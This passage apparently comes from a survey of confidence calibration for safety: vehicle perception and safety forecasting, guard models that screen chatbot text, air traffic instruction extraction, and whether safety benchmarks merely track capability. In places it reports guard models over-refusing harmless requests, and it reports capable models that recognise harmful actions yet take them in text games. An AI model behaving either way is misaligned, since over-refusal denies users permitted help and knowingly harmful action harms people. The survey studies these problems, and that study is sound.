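| Pure Pursuit | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Stanley | 0 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Simplified kinematic steering | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

All three controllers used the same perception networks and the same network for the sets. Different steering puts the car in different positions, which changes what the camera records next and how the controller responds to an error. A developer therefore has to test error bounds with the controller that will use them. The results cover only three road layouts, and the training data also came from three layouts.

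Bounds like these are easier than confidence scores to connect to a safety requirement. The lane-centring requirement described earlier limits the position error to 0.66 metres, and a developer can check directly whether a range in metres stays within that limit. The 91.2% figure would still need a limit on consecutive failures.

### Forecasting whether the system will stay safe

A developer can also train a network to predict whether the whole system will still be safe a moment later. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) record a system in operation, label each moment as safe or unsafe, and train a network to predict a later label from the current and earlier camera images. The labels reflect the controller's behaviour, the time available and any objects the system missed, none of which an ordinary confidence score includes.

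They tested the method on a simulated racing car that must stay on its track, a simulated cart that must balance a pole, and a small physical car, the Donkey Car, that must stay in the right-hand lane. Some forecasters predicted safety directly, while others first predicted what the camera would record and then judged whether that was safe. The second approach worked best on the racing car, but on the physical car a simple network that predicted safety directly did about as well.

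The raw forecasts were often badly calibrated, so Mao and colleagues corrected them with standard methods such as isotonic regression. The table shows results for the simple direct network. In the last column, the network had to choose between "safe" and "unsafe".

| System and forecast length | ECE before correction | ECE after correction | Unsafe situations called safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 60 frames | 0.072 | 0.008 | 27% |
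| Racing car, 180 frames | 0.139 | 0.009 | 54% |
| Donkey Car, 30 frames | 0.066 | 0.029 | 26% |
| Donkey Car, 90 frames | 0.280 | 0.075 | 43% |

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still miss half of the dangerous situations. If the car stays safe in 60% of the cases where the forecast probability of safety is 0.6, the forecast is perfectly calibrated, but a system that treats all these cases as safe is wrong 40% of the time. A developer can require a forecast of 0.95 before the car carries on, but this leads to many more interventions.

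Mao and colleagues also used conformal prediction to put error bounds on the forecasts. The bounds were meant to hold 95% of the time, and they held in 96% of tests on the racing car and almost 99% on the Donkey Car. The average bound for the Donkey Car was 0.06, so a forecast of 0.90 has a range of 0.84 to 0.96. This range applies to the average of a group of similar forecasts and does not guarantee the accuracy of any single forecast. It is also too wide to tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk, and safety targets are usually far below 1%.

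Later work from the same laboratory, *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, tested such forecasts under changed conditions on a Donkey Car, which drove around an indoor track about 20 metres long. The changes were darkness, blurred images, disturbed steering and throttle commands, and processing delays. An overhead camera measured the car's distance from its intended path, and the car counted as unsafe when that distance was too large.

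The researchers used a form of temperature scaling in which the temperature rises when conditions look unusual:

$$T = T_k\,e^{\,w_\rho \rho + w_\delta \delta}$$

The base temperature T_k depends on how far ahead the method forecasts. The score ρ is high when a network trained on normal images reconstructs the current ones badly, and δ is high when the car's movements or commands are unusual. The weights w come from calibration data with other kinds of disturbance. The method also averages the forecasts for each image and eight slightly altered copies of it.

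| Method | Average ECE in the four changed conditions |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.274 |
| Ordinary temperature scaling | 0.218 |
| Best existing method | 0.184 |
| New method | 0.116 |

The new method reduced the error by 37% compared with the best existing one. Nearly all the benefit came from the altered copies and the image score ρ. Adding δ made no significant difference, even for faults in the steering commands, because a steering fault soon takes the car to places where the images look unusual too.

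Raising the temperature moves a forecast towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence but adds little information about which moments are dangerous. The uncorrected forecaster separated safe from unsafe moments with an AUROC of 0.944 in normal conditions and 0.676 in darkness. For the longest forecasts in darkness, the AUROC was 0.547, barely better than chance. An ECE of 0.116 means the forecast probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by almost 12 percentage points on average. About half of the normal driving data counted as unsafe, so the experiment provides little evidence about forecasting rare accidents.

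Forecasting safety directly still seems most likely to track what a safety requirement is about, but it has drawbacks. The developer needs many examples of failures. Mao and colleagues spent five to ten hours labelling over 10,000 Donkey Car images. The forecast also misses hazards the camera can't see, such as a worn brake. And it applies only to the controller that produced the training data, so a new controller requires new data and a new calibration.

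Acting on a forecast also makes it harder to check. If the forecast is 0.7 and the car slows down and stays safe, nobody can tell whether it would have stayed safe anyway. Developers therefore have to check the forecasts with the intervention switched off, then test the complete system separately. Neither team let the forecasts control the car.

### Does better calibration reduce accidents?

Higher confidence does not by itself make a system safer. A developer can raise every confidence score by lowering the temperature, without correcting any answers. If the confidence threshold for acting on an answer stays the same, the system will act on more wrong answers.

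Better calibration can make a system safer, but only if some part of the system uses the score as a probability. Suppose a confident error causes harm half the time and using the fallback causes harm 2.5% of the time. The rule from the previous section then gives a threshold of 0.95. A model scores 800 predictions at 0.99, of which 99% are right, and another 200 at 0.96, of which only 80% are right.

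| | Wrong predictions acted on | Uses of the fallback | Expected harmful outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, threshold 0.95 | 48 | 0 | 24 |
| Corrected scores, threshold 0.95 | 8 | 200 | 9 |
| Original scores, threshold 0.97 | 8 | 200 | 9 |

Correcting the scores prevents 15 harmful outcomes. The last row shows that a developer who set the threshold by counting errors would have got the same result without correcting them. The benefit of calibration therefore depends on how the developer chose the threshold, which calibration measures such as ECE do not take into account.

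Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, came closest to testing the claim. A simulated robot travels 36 metres along a corridor with pedestrians. Its planner estimates the probability of a collision for many possible paths, penalises risky ones and rejects those above a limit. The estimate depends on how uncertain the robot's own position is and how uncertain the pedestrians' movements are. Serfling and colleagues deliberately made each uncertainty too small or too large, then compared predicted with observed collisions. They counted a collision for every time step in which a pedestrian was within 0.8 metres. These are the results for the most crowded corridor:

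| Uncertainty about pedestrians | Uncertainty about own position | Predicted collision rate | Observed collision rate | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Too small | 0.09% | 4.8% | 88% |
| Too small | Too large | 0.04% | 5.3% | 47% |
| Too large | Too small | 1.59% | 4.1% | 95% |
| Too large | Too large | 0.76% | 4.8% | 67% |

The robot had the fewest collisions and reached the goal most often with the setting that gave the most realistic predictions, although it also moved more slowly. But in the least crowded corridor, the same setting had the highest observed collision rate of the four settings, 1.6%, even though its predictions were again proportionally the closest to what happened.

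Far fewer runs succeeded when both uncertainties were too large than when only the uncertainty about pedestrians was. Serfling and colleagues explain this as probability dilution. Suppose a pedestrian's most likely position is where the robot is heading, and a collision happens if the pedestrian is within 0.4 metres of that point in both directions. If the position has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres in each direction, the collision probability is 91%. If the standard deviation is 2 metres, the probability is spread over a much larger area, and the collision probability falls to 2.5%. A planner with a limit of 5% would then accept the path and drive straight at the pedestrian's most likely position.

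The experiment is a convincing warning against inflating uncertainty as a safety margin, but it can't establish that better calibration reduces accidents. The predicted collision rate was too low in all 12 combinations of settings and corridors, so the comparison contains no well-calibrated case. Changing the position settings altered the stated uncertainty, but may also have altered the robot's estimate of where it was. One formula in the paper sets the planner's limit at 5% and another sets it at 95%, so it is unclear how often the limit affected the robot's choices.

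The Brier scores that Serfling and colleagues report do not show that calibration prevented collisions either. When every predicted probability is close to zero, the Brier score is almost the same as the collision rate. In the first row of the table, the Brier score is 0.047 and the collision rate is 4.8%. A lower Brier score then mostly shows that there were fewer collisions.

The next table compares what each team changed and measured.

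| Study | What the researchers changed | Did the system act on it? | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grewal and colleagues | The type of monitor | No | Warnings before the car left the track |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Weather and obstructions | No | Confidence at the stopping distance |
| Mao and colleagues | Calibration of safety forecasts | No | Accuracy and calibration of the forecasts |
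| *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration* | Calibration of safety forecasts | No | Calibration in changed conditions |
| Serfling and colleagues | Uncertainty about positions and movements | Yes | Collisions and completed runs |
| Miao and colleagues | Sets of possible errors, added to the estimates | Yes | Collisions and lane departures |

No team has changed the calibration of a perception network's confidence score, let the system act on that score and counted the accidents. This test would be simple to set up in a simulator. A developer could make several versions of one detector that give the same answers with differently calibrated scores. Each version would drive the same routes with the same planner, fallback and threshold, and the developer would count collisions and completed routes. If the accident rates differed, the developer could tune the threshold separately for each version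 and repeat the test to see whether the difference remained.

The test would need about 2,300 drives for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1% in the share of drives with a collision, at the usual 5% significance level. Serfling and colleagues ran at least 100 drives for each setting, which is enough to detect large differences in completed runs but not a change in the rate of rare accidents.

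## Confidence and safe behaviour in language models

Researchers use "confidence" for at least three things in a language model: the probability it assigns to the words it produces, the agreement between its answers to a repeated question, and the percentage it gives when asked how sure it is.

### Probability, agreement and stated confidence

A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a softmax probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs*, give the probability of a whole text as the product of these values:

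$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here w is a token and t is its position. The product shrinks as the text gets longer. Twenty tokens that each have a probability of 0.95 have a joint probability of only 0.36. Averaging the token probabilities avoids this problem but can hide a single token with a low probability. Suppose a model writes down a pilot's instructions in ten tokens. Nine have a probability of 0.99, and one, a digit of the altitude, has a probability of 0.60. The average is 0.95, although the altitude may well be wrong.

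Token probability also depends on wording. A true answer that people can phrase in many ways may have a low probability for each phrasing, while a popular false claim may have a high one. The measure works best when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. On multiple-choice questions, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) found that calibration error was on average 11.5% higher in models trained for conversation than in models trained only to predict text.

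To measure agreement, a developer asks the same question several times and lets the model choose its tokens at random. If nine of ten answers have the same meaning, the agreement is 0.9. Unstable answers are a useful warning, but a model can also repeat a mistake. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a model that writes its reasoning before classifying a text as harmful or harmless. Generating the reasoning again changed the verdict for only 2.5% of texts. The model's F1 score was about 79%, so it probably repeated most of its errors.

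A confidence percentage in a language model's answer is generated text like the rest of the answer, and it need not match how often the model is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls such statements unreliable and sensitive to the wording of the question. A developer can check these percentages against the model's accuracy, as with any other score, but has to repeat the check after rewording the question.

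At best, all three measures indicate whether an answer is correct. If someone asks how to build a weapon, a correct answer is more dangerous than a wrong one, and the model may give the correct answer with high probability, repeat it every time and state that it is 99% sure. Confidence relates directly to harm only when the model is asked to judge whether something is harmful.

### Models that screen for harmful text

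A guard model answers exactly that question. It reads a user's request or another model's reply and classifies it as safe or unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, calculate its confidence from the logits z of the two possible verdicts:

$$p(\text{unsafe})=\frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}}+e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

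The formula ignores all tokens except "safe" and "unsafe". If a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 2%, "safe" 1% and other tokens the remaining 97%, the formula still returns 0.67.

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. The models' average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% for requests and from 11.4% to 28.0% for replies. Several guards gave most of their verdicts a score above 0.9. Calibration also depended on which model wrote the reply. Llama Guard 2's ECE was 5.8% on replies from one model and 39.4% on replies from another.

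On jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards, the guard WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. Overconfidence, which Liu and colleagues report for guards in general, can't alone explain an ECE this high. With that F1 score, at most 13.4% of verdicts can be wrong, so overconfidence could add at most 13.4 points to the ECE. Either many correct verdicts had confidence scores that were too low, or the two figures describe different sets of verdicts.

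Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 13 newer and older guards on seven datasets they had not used to train their own model, LLaDA-Guard. The table shows six of the guards. The last column is the share of requests that each guard wrongly labelled unsafe in a test of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito.

| Guard model | Average ECE | Average F1 | Harmless requests called unsafe |
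|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 84.9% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 78.1% | 5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 84.8% | 23% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 82.8% | 20% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 16.1% | 35.7% | 2% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 70.1% | 72% |

Llama Guard 3 was better calibrated than WildGuard but had a lower F1 score, so an operator can't choose a guard by ECE alone. ECE also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Granite Guardian's ECE was 3.3% on one set of replies and 65.4% on the harmless requests.

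LLaDA-Guard works differently from the others. It hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can predict them, first on the assumption that the text is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. The score s is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$s=\log p(\text{text}\mid\text{unsafe})-\log p(\text{text}\mid\text{safe}),\qquad p(\text{unsafe})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

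A score of 2 converts to an 88% probability that a text is unsafe, assuming that half of all texts are unsafe. If only one text in 100 is unsafe, as might be true of an ordinary chat service, the probability for the same score falls to 7% by Bayes' rule. An operator therefore has to calibrate a guard on traffic with a realistic share of harmful requests.

### Thresholds for guard models

Operators usually want few false alarms, so they need scores that they can set a threshold on. The reasoning model in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* gave 99.8% of texts a score of almost exactly 0 or 1. A harmless text with a score of 1 causes a false alarm at any threshold. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless texts, the model kept about a tenth of its recall. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) also found that reasoning can raise a detector's accuracy while lowering its recall under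 strict limits on false alarms.

The researchers' own guard, ResponseGuard, outputs a verdict without any written reasoning. Its ECE was 4.3%, and temperature scaling reduced it to 1.5%. The guard's error rate was 17.2% on all cases, but 5.5% when it sent the least confident half for further review. About 29% of its verdicts on the half sent for review would have been wrong, so the confidence scores identified the harder cases. But a person or a slower model would have to review half of all traffic, and the guard would still make confident errors on 2.8% of all texts.

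Such a threshold may not carry over to other kinds of text. *UniGuard* (2026) tuned one on development data and applied it to unfamiliar uses, such as checking the actions of an AI agent. Without calibration training, the guard had a high F1 score on the cases it accepted, but only because it accepted a few easy ones and deferred most of the rest. With the training, it decided many more cases itself.

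A guard can also check a reply while the model is still writing it. Xie and colleagues found that monitors could identify most unsafe outputs from the first quarter of the text. ResponseGuard interrupted 95% of harmful replies before they ended, typically after 7% of the text. At the same threshold, it interrupted 28.5% of harmless replies.

### Weighting errors in air traffic instructions

Language models can also cause harm by misunderstanding harmless text. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could extract the important parts of 500 radio messages between air traffic controllers and pilots. They asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India to rate from 0 to 10 how serious it would be to miss or misinterpret each kind of information. To turn these ratings into weights, the researchers divided each average by the highest one and rounded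 the results into a few levels. Heading, the direction an aircraft must fly, averaged 7.15 and the highest average was 8.82, which gives a ratio of 0.81 and a weight of 0.8.

| Field | Weight |
|---|---|
| Callsign, altitude, runway | 1.0 |
| Heading, waypoint, taxiway | 0.8 |
| Condition, such as "after landing" | 0.5 |
| Radio frequency, speed | 0.4 |
| Name of the control unit | 0.2 |

The score for an instruction is a weighted geometric mean:

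$$\text{Score}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\log(\varepsilon+m_i)}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

Here w is a field's weight, m is 1 if the model found the field and 0 if it did not, and ε is 0.00001, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. In practice, the score is ε raised to the missed fields' share of the total weight.

Suppose an instruction contains a callsign, a heading, a control unit and a frequency, with a total weight of 2.4. If the model misses only the heading, which carries a third of the weight, the geometric mean gives a score of 0.02, while an ordinary weighted average would give 0.67. If it misses only the frequency, the geometric mean gives 0.15 and the ordinary average 0.83. The geometric mean prevents a model from making up for a missed heading by getting less important fields right.

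Without examples or extra training, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 0.737 but a consequence-weighted score of 0.541. Chang and colleagues interpret this kind of gap as evidence that ordinary scores overstate reliability. However, most of the gap comes from the geometric mean and very little from the controllers' weights. Equal weights would only change the score from 0.541 to 0.530, while an ordinary average with the controllers' weights would give 0.774, which is higher than F1. Chang and colleagues also write that changing the constant ε leaves the reported scores the same, but setting it to 0.001 would change the score for the lost heading in the example from 0.02 to 0.10.

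Controllers' judgements support the harsher formula, the geometric score. When controllers rated how well 200 model outputs preserved the meaning of an instruction, their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the geometric score, 0.59 with the weighted average and 0.44 with F1. These ratings are expert opinions about written outputs that no aircraft acted on.

Chang and colleagues then used similar weights in training. Their loss multiplies the usual penalty for each token, CE, by a weight α:

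$$L=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathrm{CE}_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}$$

Tokens in altitudes, headings, callsigns and runways have the highest weights. They trained the same open model, Qwen3-8B, with the ordinary loss and with this one:

| Measure | Ordinary loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence-weighted score | 0.515 | 0.686 |
| Recall for headings | 20.8% | 67.7% |
| F1 | 0.700 | 0.772 |
| Instructions with every action and required field correct | 39.6% | 58.4% |

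The weighted loss may not explain all of the improvement, because the model trained with it went through the training data three times and the other only twice. The rise in heading recall also exaggerates the gain in safety. A heading counts as missed if the model finds the right number but marks the wrong stretch of words, for example by including "turn left". Among models without extra training, Qwen3-8B kept the number somewhere suitable in 74% of cases, and the best model did so in 94%. Adding rules and examples to the prompt raised average heading recall in four models from 20.9% to 76.9% without any training. Much of the improvement with the weighted loss could therefore come from learning where to draw the boundaries.

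A model can extract the right fields and still misjudge risk. In a second test, models judged the risk when a pilot repeated an instruction incorrectly. GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus had nearly equal extraction scores (0.338 and 0.343), but GPT-4o mini underestimated the risk at a rate of 45.9%, compared with 4.9% for Qwen-Plus.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety or capability?

Developers also report scores on general safety benchmarks, which are collections of test questions or tasks. In 2024, Ren and colleagues examined how closely these scores follow a model's general ability. They combined results from 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the direction in which the models' results varied most. They calculated the rank correlation between this capability score and the score on each safety benchmark across their chat models. In the table, a higher benchmark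 score always means safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists requests written to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
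| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

A strong positive correlation between a benchmark's scores and model capability weakens the benchmark as a measure of safety, because a developer can raise the score by training a larger model. Suppose a new model scores 70 on a benchmark where its predecessor scored 60, and its greater capability alone would predict 69. Safety work can then account for about one point of the increase. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains from capability as progress on safety.

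The property may still matter. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect, whatever the cause. But the same increase in capability can make a model more dangerous in other ways, as the WMDP result suggests. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because a test with random scores would also have one.

Brier scores, which improve when a model is right more often, have the same weakness. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between models' Brier scores and their accuracy on multiple-choice questions, compared with only 0.20 between a measure of calibration alone and accuracy.

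*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of analysis with 53 models and 48 usable benchmarks. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often matched capability rankings more closely than they matched rankings on other tests of the same safety concept. The main patterns were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

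One example is the accuracy score of BBQ, often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. It correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A typical question describes a man and a woman who go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, but a model may choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues add that low agreement between safety benchmarks is not necessarily a fault, since a concept like bias may have several separate parts.

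In tests of refusal, by contrast, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer who reports only the refusal rate on harmful requests can therefore improve it by making the model refuse almost everything.

The relation between safety and capability is less clear for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and a misalignment measure across 21 models, but only −0.16 after expanding the group to 40. The interval for ranks used earlier gives a range of about −0.45 to 0.16 for the second correlation. Models of similar capability from different organisations also had different safety scores, so capability alone did not determine those scores.

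Ren and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to do better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can identify what is harmful, but worse on MACHIAVELLI, which tests whether it avoids harm. This suggests that a model may take an action even if it correctly identifies that action as harmful.
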